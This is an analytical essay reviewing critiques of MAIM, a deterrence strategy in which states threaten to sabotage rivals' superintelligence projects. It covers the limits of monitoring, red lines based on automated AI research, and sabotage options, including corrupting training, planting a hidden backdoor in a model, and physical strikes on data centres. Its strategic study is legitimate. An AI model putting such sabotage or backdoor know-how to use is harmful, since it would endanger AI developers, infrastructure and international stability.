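In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case that MAIM requires more of intelligence agencies than they can deliver. He says chips, compute and data centres are worth tracking, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much and are much harder to see.

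Arnold's main example is R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models. He cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, that R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Later evidence supports his view that design mattered. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee quoted Nvidia as attributing R1's performance to designing its algorithms, software and hardware together. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A rival that knew exactly how many H800s DeepSeek had could still have underestimated what the company would do with them.

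But R1 is limited evidence against MAIM. DeepSeek was catching up with American companies, and a state has much less reason to sabotage a rival that is catching up than one that is pulling far ahead. R1 shows that hardware can be a misleading guide to progress, but not that a country could gain a decisive lead without anyone noticing.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last. If GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had continued the trend, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. But OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company had started from a smaller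 model and concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities.

A rival that judged OpenAI by the size of its training runs might have thought the company was slowing down. Tracking its total computing capacity, which was growing quickly, would have made this mistake less likely. Epoch AI expected the next model in the series to use more training compute, so GPT-5 may have been an exception. Even so, one exception could be enough to mislead a rival about the model that mattered.

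### Fast progress and scattered work

The second problem Arnold raises is that a breakthrough could happen too quickly for MAIM to work. MAIM assumes that rivals will have time to notice a dangerous project, confirm what it is and respond. Arnold worries that they may not, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. Each side would know that the other might be close to a breakthrough, and might fear an attack and decide to attack first. The other side, expecting this, would have a reason to move even sooner.

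Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Those projections are about something that has never happened, so they aren't conclusive. Even if the process did take months, a rival would have to notice when it began. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Satellites can follow that whole process, but switching the chips inside from ordinary research to a recursion would require no construction.

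A third difficulty is that AI development is spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States working on leading models, some of them with several sites. He thinks China has the easier job, because security at Western companies is poor and American intelligence would find Chinese companies harder to infiltrate. However, the United States benefits from leading Chinese companies increasingly publishing their models, which anyone can then study.

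Developers can also spread one training run across several sites. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster of chips because no single cluster was big enough, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. China may be able to do this over much greater distances. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that in December 2025 China switched on a computing network that links 40 cities and is claimed to be 98% as efficient as a single data centre. Introl is a data centre vendor, and the claimed efficiency does not show that anyone has trained a leading model across the network.

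If long-distance training becomes practical, a state could divide a large project among sites that each look unremarkable. It would still need the chips and the electricity, so its total capacity would remain partly visible, but rivals would have more trouble telling which sites belonged to the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could help inspect such projects in the far future, when development can be less concentrated. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might not arrive until after the critical moment.

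### Spying, deception and the threshold

Since satellites can't show what a data centre is doing, states would have to rely heavily on spies and hackers. The fourth problem Arnold raises is that this could make conflict more likely. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. He also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced, because rivals are less likely to sabotage a project that seems harmless.

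AI may make deception easier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, imagines advanced AI inserting fake images into a satellite feed. He also notes that Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that imitate the heat and radar signals of real equipment. He is concerned with hiding nuclear forces, but a state could try the same tricks with data centres. It couldn't easily conceal a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, but it might run the fans at an idle building or make a busy one look idle.

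More broadly, Rehman doubts that there will be a clear sign when someone builds the first superintelligence, or when AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. People may recognise superintelligence only gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. By contrast, American and British aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive particles in the weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. MAIM would require leaders to accept much weaker evidence, before the project was finished.

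### False alarms and the decision to attack

Arnold distinguishes false positives, such as mistaking a national cloud computing programme for a race to superintelligence, from false negatives, such as failing to notice a powerful new model design. False positives could be common even if the rival's spies were good.

Suppose a state is watching 200 foreign data centres, and 10 of them are working on something destabilising. If its spies flag 80% of the dangerous sites and 10% of the 190 harmless ones, they will flag 8 dangerous sites and 19 harmless ones, so only about 30% of the flagged sites will be dangerous. Harmless sites are so much more common that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct warnings.

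Whether the state should attack a flagged site depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that the site is dangerous, B the benefit of stopping a dangerous project, and H the harm from attacking a harmless site, including any retaliation. If attacks always work, then on a simple view an attack is worthwhile when

q × B > (1 − q) × H.

For a flagged site, q is 8/27, so an attack is worthwhile if B is more than about 2.4 times H. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival could easily believe that B was this large. It would then attack knowing that about 70% of its targets were harmless. If B were 100 times H, attacking the 173 sites that the spies had not flagged would also be worthwhile under the formula, because 2 of them are dangerous.

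Attacking so readily would also undermine deterrence. A state has a reason to give up a dangerous project only if doing so makes an attack much less likely. Giving up the project reduces the site's risk of attack from 80% to 10% if the rival attacks only flagged sites, but doesn't reduce it at all if the rival would attack every large data centre.

Better information would help a good deal. If the state had a second source with the same error rates and attacked only the sites that both sources flagged, about 77% of its targets would be dangerous. But it would miss 36% of the dangerous sites instead of 20%. The improvement also depends on the two sources making their mistakes independently, so a deception that fooled both would remove much of the benefit.

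### Could MAIM improve the view?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold and Rehman that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility, such as inspections and checks on where chips are.

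This is a good reply if the only alternative is an unrestrained race. In the invented example, inspections that cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of flagged sites that were dangerous from about 30% to about 80%. But a chip treaty would also include inspections, so they don't give MAIM an advantage over a treaty. The reply also doesn't cover how states would avoid mistakes before inspections began.

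Abecassis argues that MAIM may not be able to bring about inspections. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand them. Yet a state can't convincingly threaten to attack dangerous projects unless it can tell which ones are dangerous. If it needs inspections to find that out, Abecassis says, the argument is circular.

He considers whether a state could break the circle by threatening ordinary data centres, or things unrelated to AI, until its rival admits inspectors. He expects states to resist such blackmail, and thinks any openness won this way would need very careful checking.

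A more limited threat might be easier to defend. A state could demand to inspect the large sites it can see from space and threaten to sabotage any that refused. It would not need to know what was happening inside, because a refusal is obvious. But harmless sites might refuse too, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Suppose the state asked to inspect the 27 flagged sites and all 8 dangerous ones refused. If half of the harmless sites also refused, fewer than half of the refusals would come from dangerous sites. If only a tenth of the harmless sites refused, about 80% of the refusals would come from dangerous sites.

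The threat would therefore be more credible if inspections revealed little about a company's ordinary business, which is a reason to develop the confidential AI inspections described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Treating a lack of cooperation as proof can also lead to mistakes. Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

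Abecassis would rather states watched for earlier signs that are easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could then act on evidence from satellites and trade records, without working out what the chips are being used for. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, because it would restrict harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

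## What would count as crossing the line?

Even a state with excellent spies has to tell them what to look for. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, mainly suggests looking for an intelligence recursion, which requires fully autonomous research and not just the AI assistance that companies already use. Abecassis's essay for MIRI quotes a post in which Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line.

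There are good reasons to draw the line at recursion. The paper argues that a state would probably lose control of a full-speed recursion, and that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Starting a recursion is also a deliberate choice, so a state can in principle decide against it.

Elsewhere the paper is less definite. It lists defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI, which are open-ended and have no clear test of success. It also warns that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. If so, the most nervous rival sets the line. Abecassis notes that an appendix lists other critical capabilities, including expert-level virology. If expert-level virology were also a trigger for sabotage, rivals might already have had grounds to attack in March 2025, because, according to the paper, some AI systems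 were beating experts on many virology tests.

### Three conditions for a red line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the threat and how the rival weighs it, while the first three concern the line itself:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Rivals can monitor the line.
3. Rivals can communicate it clearly.

His example of deterrence is the American effort to keep China from invading Taiwan. The line there is the start of a large-scale attack, and it easily meets all three conditions. China could not invade without attacking, the United States would see the attack, and both governments know what an invasion is.

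A recursion has trouble with the first condition. The unwanted action is a bid for dominance, and a state might make one while people still did some of the research. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another. AI does a share a of them, s times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s).

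If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes about nine times as fast. That is close to the paper's tenfold speedup, but it isn't recursion by the paper's definition, because people still do a tenth of the work. This calculation is simplified, since in real research tasks overlap and experiments have to wait for chips, but a large speedup doesn't require full autonomy. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a similar criticism of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. METR thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

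A state could also exploit the definition by keeping a few people to approve whatever the AI systems propose.

Abecassis's own first objection is about gradual progress. He expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly, which would let a state advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic called "salami slicing". Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem. A rival could announce that it will not tolerate fully automated research, but there may be no clear day on which the research becomes fully automated.

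One remedy would be to draw the line at the ability to run a recursion, before anyone runs one. But AI systems tend to improve at many things together. A company that builds the best model for programming has probably also made it better at AI research, even unintentionally. The line would therefore have to cover most leading models, including commercial ones, although the paper's proposal is meant to let ordinary AI development continue.

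Testing each model once wouldn't be enough either, because models can improve after their main training. A model that was below the line when inspectors tested it could be above it a few months later.

Rivals that wait until a recursion is running may have too little time to respond. Abecassis calls this "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He worries that a state could move very quickly from autonomous software development, which is acceptable, to something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Drawing the line earlier would leave more room for error, but it would also catch ordinary products.

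### What a rival could have known in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own research that provide a test of these objections, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

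The figures use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

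By the paper's definition, Anthropic had not begun a recursion, but only because people still supervised the work. It already had the "fleet of thousands" in Hendrycks's example, with about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company could remove some of the supervision without adding a chip or changing anything a satellite could see.

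A rival would also have had to decide whether to believe the figures. Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. MAIM would give companies another reason to be careful with such numbers, because if rivals treated a certain level of automation as grounds for sabotage, a company that published its level would show them how close it was to being attacked.

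OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These milestones are a poor guide for a rival because OpenAI decides what counts as an intern or a researcher.

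The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

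This is strong evidence that a recursion fails Abecassis's first condition, because a large acceleration came before full autonomy. Suppose a rival starts six months behind and keeps the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. The rival might well be alarmed, although nobody has crossed the line. The gap would grow less if the rival were also using AI to speed up its research.

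The assessment also shows how hard the line would be to monitor, even with access no foreign inspector is likely to get. METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

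A rival that studied only Anthropic's released models could have missed the acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models alone are consistent with a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models included. The risk report Anthropic published in August could also have misled a rival. METR found that it understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

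Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As thezvi reports, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. If a company with all its data needs weeks to say whether it has crossed its own threshold, a foreign government would struggle to judge this in a crisis.

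If the line is full autonomy, a rival had no grounds by early November 2026 to say that Anthropic had crossed it. If the line is research that AI has made much faster, Anthropic probably crossed it at some point in the preceding year, but nobody outside the company could have named the month.

Defenders of MAIM could fairly count this as a success. People were still directing the research, so sabotage would have been a wild overreaction, and a line at full autonomy did not justify it. MAIM will face a harder test as the last human roles shrink. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Anthropic's published series is too short for much confidence in this, but if he is roughly right, governments have little time to agree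 on what the line means.

### Does the line have to be exact?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics ask too much of a red line. They think a recursion is a usable one, because sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were engineering the next generation by themselves. They also expect a recursion to take long enough for rivals to respond. If it moved faster than that, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

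More fundamentally, they deny that deterrence needs an exact line drawn in advance. Deterrence is meant to shape what a rival thinks it is risking, and a state can do that through deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks as well as exact thresholds. Their main example is cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

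Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to laws. Courts routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable", and people still adjust their behaviour. Tax law is written to be precise, and they consider it especially fragile. They agree that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. They would start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through detailed talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from early, limited escalation that it had gone too far.

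The comparison with tax law is a good one, because people can work out how to stay just within an exact rule. A state could do this by keeping a few people to approve the research its AI systems do. That would be riskier under a vaguer warning against research "essentially" run by AI.

The power grid is a weaker analogy. States don't disable foreign grids as part of their normal activities, so a state gives up almost nothing by staying far from the line. An AI company, however, moves towards a recursion whenever it gives its researchers better tools. To keep its distance, it would have to forgo improvements that its competitors may be making.

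A blackout is also obvious, and the United States could investigate before it responded. A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, when the evidence is weaker. Rivals may also have had other reasons not to attack the grid, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove that ambiguity deterred them. The legal comparison is imperfect too, because a judge hears both sides and decides what was reasonable, but no court would rule on whether a data centre was running a recursion.

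Deterrence can tolerate ambiguity about the response more easily when it is clear what would trigger one. American policy on Taiwan leaves China unsure whether the United States would fight, but China knows what would count as an invasion. Under MAIM, a state could be unsure both of the response and of what would trigger it.

Ambiguity is especially poor at deterring small steps. Suppose AI leads 26% of a country's research, and its leaders believe that a rival will attack once the share reaches some secret level, which is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 27 to 100. Going up to 27% carries a 1 in 74 chance of an attack, or about 1.4%. If nothing happens, the chance at the next step is 1 in 73. The risk of each further step stays below 5% until AI leads about 80% of the research, even though a country that continues to 100% is certain to be attacked. Leaders who looked far enough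 ahead would stop early, but those who considered only the next step might not, and every step without an attack would encourage them to take another.

The strongest part of the reply seems to be that talks could narrow this uncertainty. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that officials and outside experts from both countries could keep revising the line together. The Epoch AI scale would at least give them a shared vocabulary.

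Sabotage is a less promising way to communicate a red line. A developer may mistake covert sabotage for a software bug, so a state would have to attack openly to send a clear message. It would then face the same ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja praise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 kept open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could not rule out such a response to an attack on an American data centre.

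A vague or mistaken threshold does less harm if the response is mild. The think tank IFP proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and using careful analysis to set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to shift chips and staff to spreading the use of AI or making further automation safer. A badly chosen threshold would delay some research, whereas under MAIM it could lead to the loss of a data centre.

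### Moving the line back to chips

If states drew the red line at chip manufacture or large data centres, as Abecassis prefers, they would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether rather than interrupt it near the end.

A line of this kind does better on his three conditions. A state could announce that it would not tolerate any site with more than a million H100-equivalents. Everyone would understand the number, and large sites are visible from space. But outside estimates are imprecise. If an estimate of a site's power were 40% too high, a site with 800,000 H100-equivalents could appear to have 1.1 million, so the state would need to allow a margin for error before attacking.

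A rival could build superintelligence without crossing the line if it needed little enough hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's projects fairly well as long as leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. A limit on each site would also miss a project split among several smaller sites.

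Such a line would still be deterrence rather than a negotiated cap. One state would set the limit and threaten to attack anyone who exceeded it. Its rival would not have agreed to the limit, declared its chips or let anyone count them, and the state making the threat might not stay within the limit itself.

It would also be hard to apply to existing factories and data centres, because the rival would have to give up something it has rather than refrain from building something new. A Chinese threat against advanced chip manufacturing would mostly be a threat against plants in Taiwan, which the United States already warns China not to attack.

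A clear threshold may also be set at the wrong level. In September 2024, a threshold of 200,000 H100-equivalents would have been about twice what the largest site had, and might have seemed generous. By May 2026, the largest site had nearly four times that many, and the rule would have made targets of data centres built for ordinary commercial growth. A threshold of one million would have spared every site then operating, but it would also have allowed the acceleration at Anthropic.

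METR was confident that this acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A rival watching for an unusual increase in hardware might therefore have missed it. Chips still mattered, because AI systems that do research run on them, as do their experiments, and a low enough limit would probably have slowed Anthropic down. But as AI systems get better at research, the same number of chips can produce faster progress, so a line that was safe when a state announced it may later become unsafe.

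## Would sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

Suppose a state has chosen its red line and is sure that a rival has crossed it. It now needs an attack that does enough damage to stop the project but not so much that the rival goes to war. Critics of MAIM doubt that such an attack exists.

### What sabotage can break

The mildest option is to interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or tampering with code so that the model turns out badly. Abecassis points out in his essay for MIRI that developers watch a model's performance closely during its main training, so they might well notice the sabotage long before the run was over. They could then go back to the last copy saved before the tampering, losing the work done since then and the time spent finding the problem.

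The saboteur could try again. Suppose each attack destroys ten days of the developer's work and the saboteur attacks every thirty days. The project still advances at two-thirds of its normal speed. To stop it, the saboteur would have to destroy work as fast as the developer produced it, and by then the developer would be hunting for the intruder.

Delaney describes a subtler attack that is harder to fix with backups. China might plant a hidden weakness in an American model during training, or simply claim that it had. The American military might then be afraid to use the model for anything sensitive, and a model without military uses would bring much less dominance. The developer could still continue its research, though.

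Attacks on hardware can do more lasting damage. But Abecassis says that even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. The original accounts support this figure. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 or early 2010. These centrifuges often broke anyway, but more broke than the analysts expected. The Christian Science Monitor gives a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, which would make the loss about 11.5%.

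A follow-up report from the same institute, quoted by Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not stop or even delay the build-up of enriched uranium. In October 2011, *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reported that average output had risen to about 150 kilograms a month, although Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it.

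Damage on that scale would delay an AI project only slightly. If a developer lost 11% of its chips at the start of a 90-day training run and spread the work evenly over the rest, the run would take about 101 days.

But the percentage may understate the harm to Iran. The institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had installed about 9,000 and broken about 1,000 in routine use, which left between 2,000 and 5,000 to spare. Stuxnet used up another 1,000 of those. Sabotage does the most harm when the victim can't replace what it loses. This helps the case for MAIM, because few factories make advanced chips. A state that destroyed a rival's chips and also cut off new supplies could hold the rival back for a long time.

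Later attacks on Natanz seem to have followed this logic. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. After a blackout at the site in April 2021, David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the attackers probably wanted to destroy centrifuges, since engineers can restore power quickly but a centrifuge that stops suddenly can shake itself apart. Chips have no rotors, so cutting the power to a data centre would mostly just delay its owner.

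Abecassis doubts that anyone could build a Stuxnet for AI chips that did much better than the original. A large project's hardware may be spread over many sites, vary in design and belong to different organisations. Staff who noticed the attack could also stop it by switching off the power. The argument is persuasive for a scattered project, but a single huge site full of the same chip would be an easier target.

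### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which follows the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

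Amazon divides its Emirates region into three zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. The drones knocked out two of them. As TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, this kind of backup is meant for a fire or power cut at one site, and it failed when several sites were damaged together. Customers had to set up their own backups further away. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

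The attack is good evidence that a state can damage an ordinary data centre without hypersonic missiles, but much weaker evidence that strikes would stop an AI project. The known disruption mainly affected businesses that rented cloud services. A developer racing to superintelligence would presumably keep copies of its model in several distant places. Its data centres would mostly be deep inside a great power's territory, whereas Iran's targets were just across the Gulf.

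The number of targets also matters. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, restates his doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many, because a small number of sites hold much of the capacity, but it would need to hit more than one. The largest site in May 2026 had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so even if it had been the only user of a site that size, losing the site would have left it with more than half of its capacity.

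The attacks most likely to stop a project also tend to be the most likely to start a war. The last possible attack on Delaney's list is a nuclear weapon detonated high above the United States, which would damage electronics and the power grid across a wide area. He thinks this would set AI development back by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

### Slowing a project instead of halting it

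Abecassis has also seen sabotage used in tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies in an invented crisis. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both continued to make progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

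He admits that this is a limited sample. The result of such a game also depends partly on its organisers' opinions about how much damage an attack would do. Still, the result is consistent with what happened at Natanz.

Slowing a project may be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. For example, if China is six months behind and its sabotage delays the United States by six months, the American lead disappears. In the exercises, however, both sides were sabotaging each other. If each loses six months, the gap stays the same and both reach superintelligence later. That delay would help if developers used it to make their systems safer.

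A delay is worth less once a recursion is under way. Suppose AI has made the leader's research ten times as fast, and an attack stops it for six months while the rival continues at the old pace. The rival makes six months of progress, which the leader can match in about 18 days once it resumes. So the rival would need to use the delay for something else, such as starting its own recursion, attacking again or getting the leader to agree to stop.

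### When racing still pays

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if stopping looks better than racing. Let p again be the chance that its project survives sabotage. Let G be its gain if the project succeeds, L its loss if sabotage succeeds, and S its loss if it stops voluntarily. On average, racing brings pG − (1 − p)L, while stopping brings −S. Racing therefore pays when

pG − (1 − p)L > −S.

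Suppose G is 100, L is 20 and the state loses nothing by stopping. Racing then has a positive expected value if p is above 20/120, or about 17%. To deter the state, its rivals have to convince it that sabotage would succeed more than 83% of the time.

In general, the success rate of sabotage has to be above (G + S) ÷ (G + L). The table shows how this threshold changes with the stakes.

| Gain from success (G) | Loss if sabotaged (L) | Loss from stopping (S) | Success rate that sabotage must exceed |
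|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that stopping is about as bad as being sabotaged. The fourth row expresses this objection in numbers by setting L equal to S, which makes racing the better choice at any p above zero.

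Only the difference between L and S deters the state. That difference might be small if saboteurs quietly ruined a training run, and very large if they burned down a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars. The threat of covert sabotage is therefore the weakest deterrent, although covert sabotage has the best chance of avoiding a war.

Rivals could also make stopping less painful. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. If this made stopping a gain of 10 for the United States instead of a loss, S would be −10. With G at 100 and L at 20, sabotage would have to succeed more than 75% of the time, down from 83%. A state that expects its rival to race on alone will see stopping as much more painful.

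The formula leaves out how leaders feel about risk. Abecassis thinks uncertainty could push them towards racing or away from it. He accepts that a cautious government might refuse to bet a huge investment on a project that would probably fail, even if the average result favoured racing. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may take risks they would normally avoid, and governments might hesitate to restrain private companies for fear of losing the race.

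The formula also treats sabotage as either stopping a project or failing. If attacks only delay a project, p is better understood as the chance that the state finishes far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Sabotage could then reduce p substantially without doing permanent damage. This is the best answer to Abecassis's objection that sabotage only slows projects, but it holds only while the lead is short enough for a delay to erase.

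### From denial to punishment

The preventive sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe deters mainly by denial. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, and less likely to escalate, as long as the threat is credible. But if the prize is enormous, denial has to look nearly certain to work, and he doubts that sabotage can meet that standard.

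A state with unreliable sabotage could also threaten to punish its rival by attacking targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows this at the top of its escalation ladder. The added punishment raises L. If sabotage works only half the time, L has to be more than 100 to deter the rival in the example, five times the original 20. The other 80 would have to come from damage to targets such as ports, power stations or military bases. Abecassis thinks this would turn a fairly stable threat into a far more dangerous one.

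Mazarr expects that a state with superintelligence could prevent an attack, so punishment would also have to come early. Rivals would have to inflict serious harm while the project was unfinished and its importance was still in doubt.

### Why the victim might hit back

The saboteur faces the same sort of question as the state it is threatening. Suppose it values stopping a rival's project at 100 and avoiding a war at 1,000, and expects sabotage to work 80% of the time. The average benefit is 80, so the attack makes sense only if it has less than an 8% chance of starting a war. A government might accept that risk for a cyberattack it could deny, but would find it much harder to accept for a missile strike.

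The 2018 American nuclear posture review shows how high the risk might look from Beijing. Wildeford and Delaney read it as covering damaging cyberattacks, but the wording quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, is broader and vaguer. Under it, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" such as those on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

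The passage doesn't mention cyberattacks, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* interprets it as covering a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid. NTI calls the change from the 2010 review unprecedented, while an official at a U.S. Department of War briefing said the review only clarified long-standing policy. Nobody specified what makes an attack "significant" or "strategic".

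Destroying a power station that supplied a data centre would fit this description much better than secretly spoiling a training run. Even after such an attack, the review doesn't commit the United States to respond with nuclear weapons, and a president in a crisis would probably care more about the circumstances than the wording of an old document.

States have sabotaged other countries' strategic projects without immediately causing a war. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the explosion of 2020 or the blackout of 2021. But Iran was much weaker than the states it suspected and had no nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, so there is little experience of what would follow a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, and he worries that the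 victim might see a limited strike as part of a wider assault.

Delaney lists some options between hacking and missiles. A state might secretly hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its grid connection, or it might assassinate leading AI researchers. But a government seems unlikely to regard a series of murders as milder than a missile strike on an empty building.

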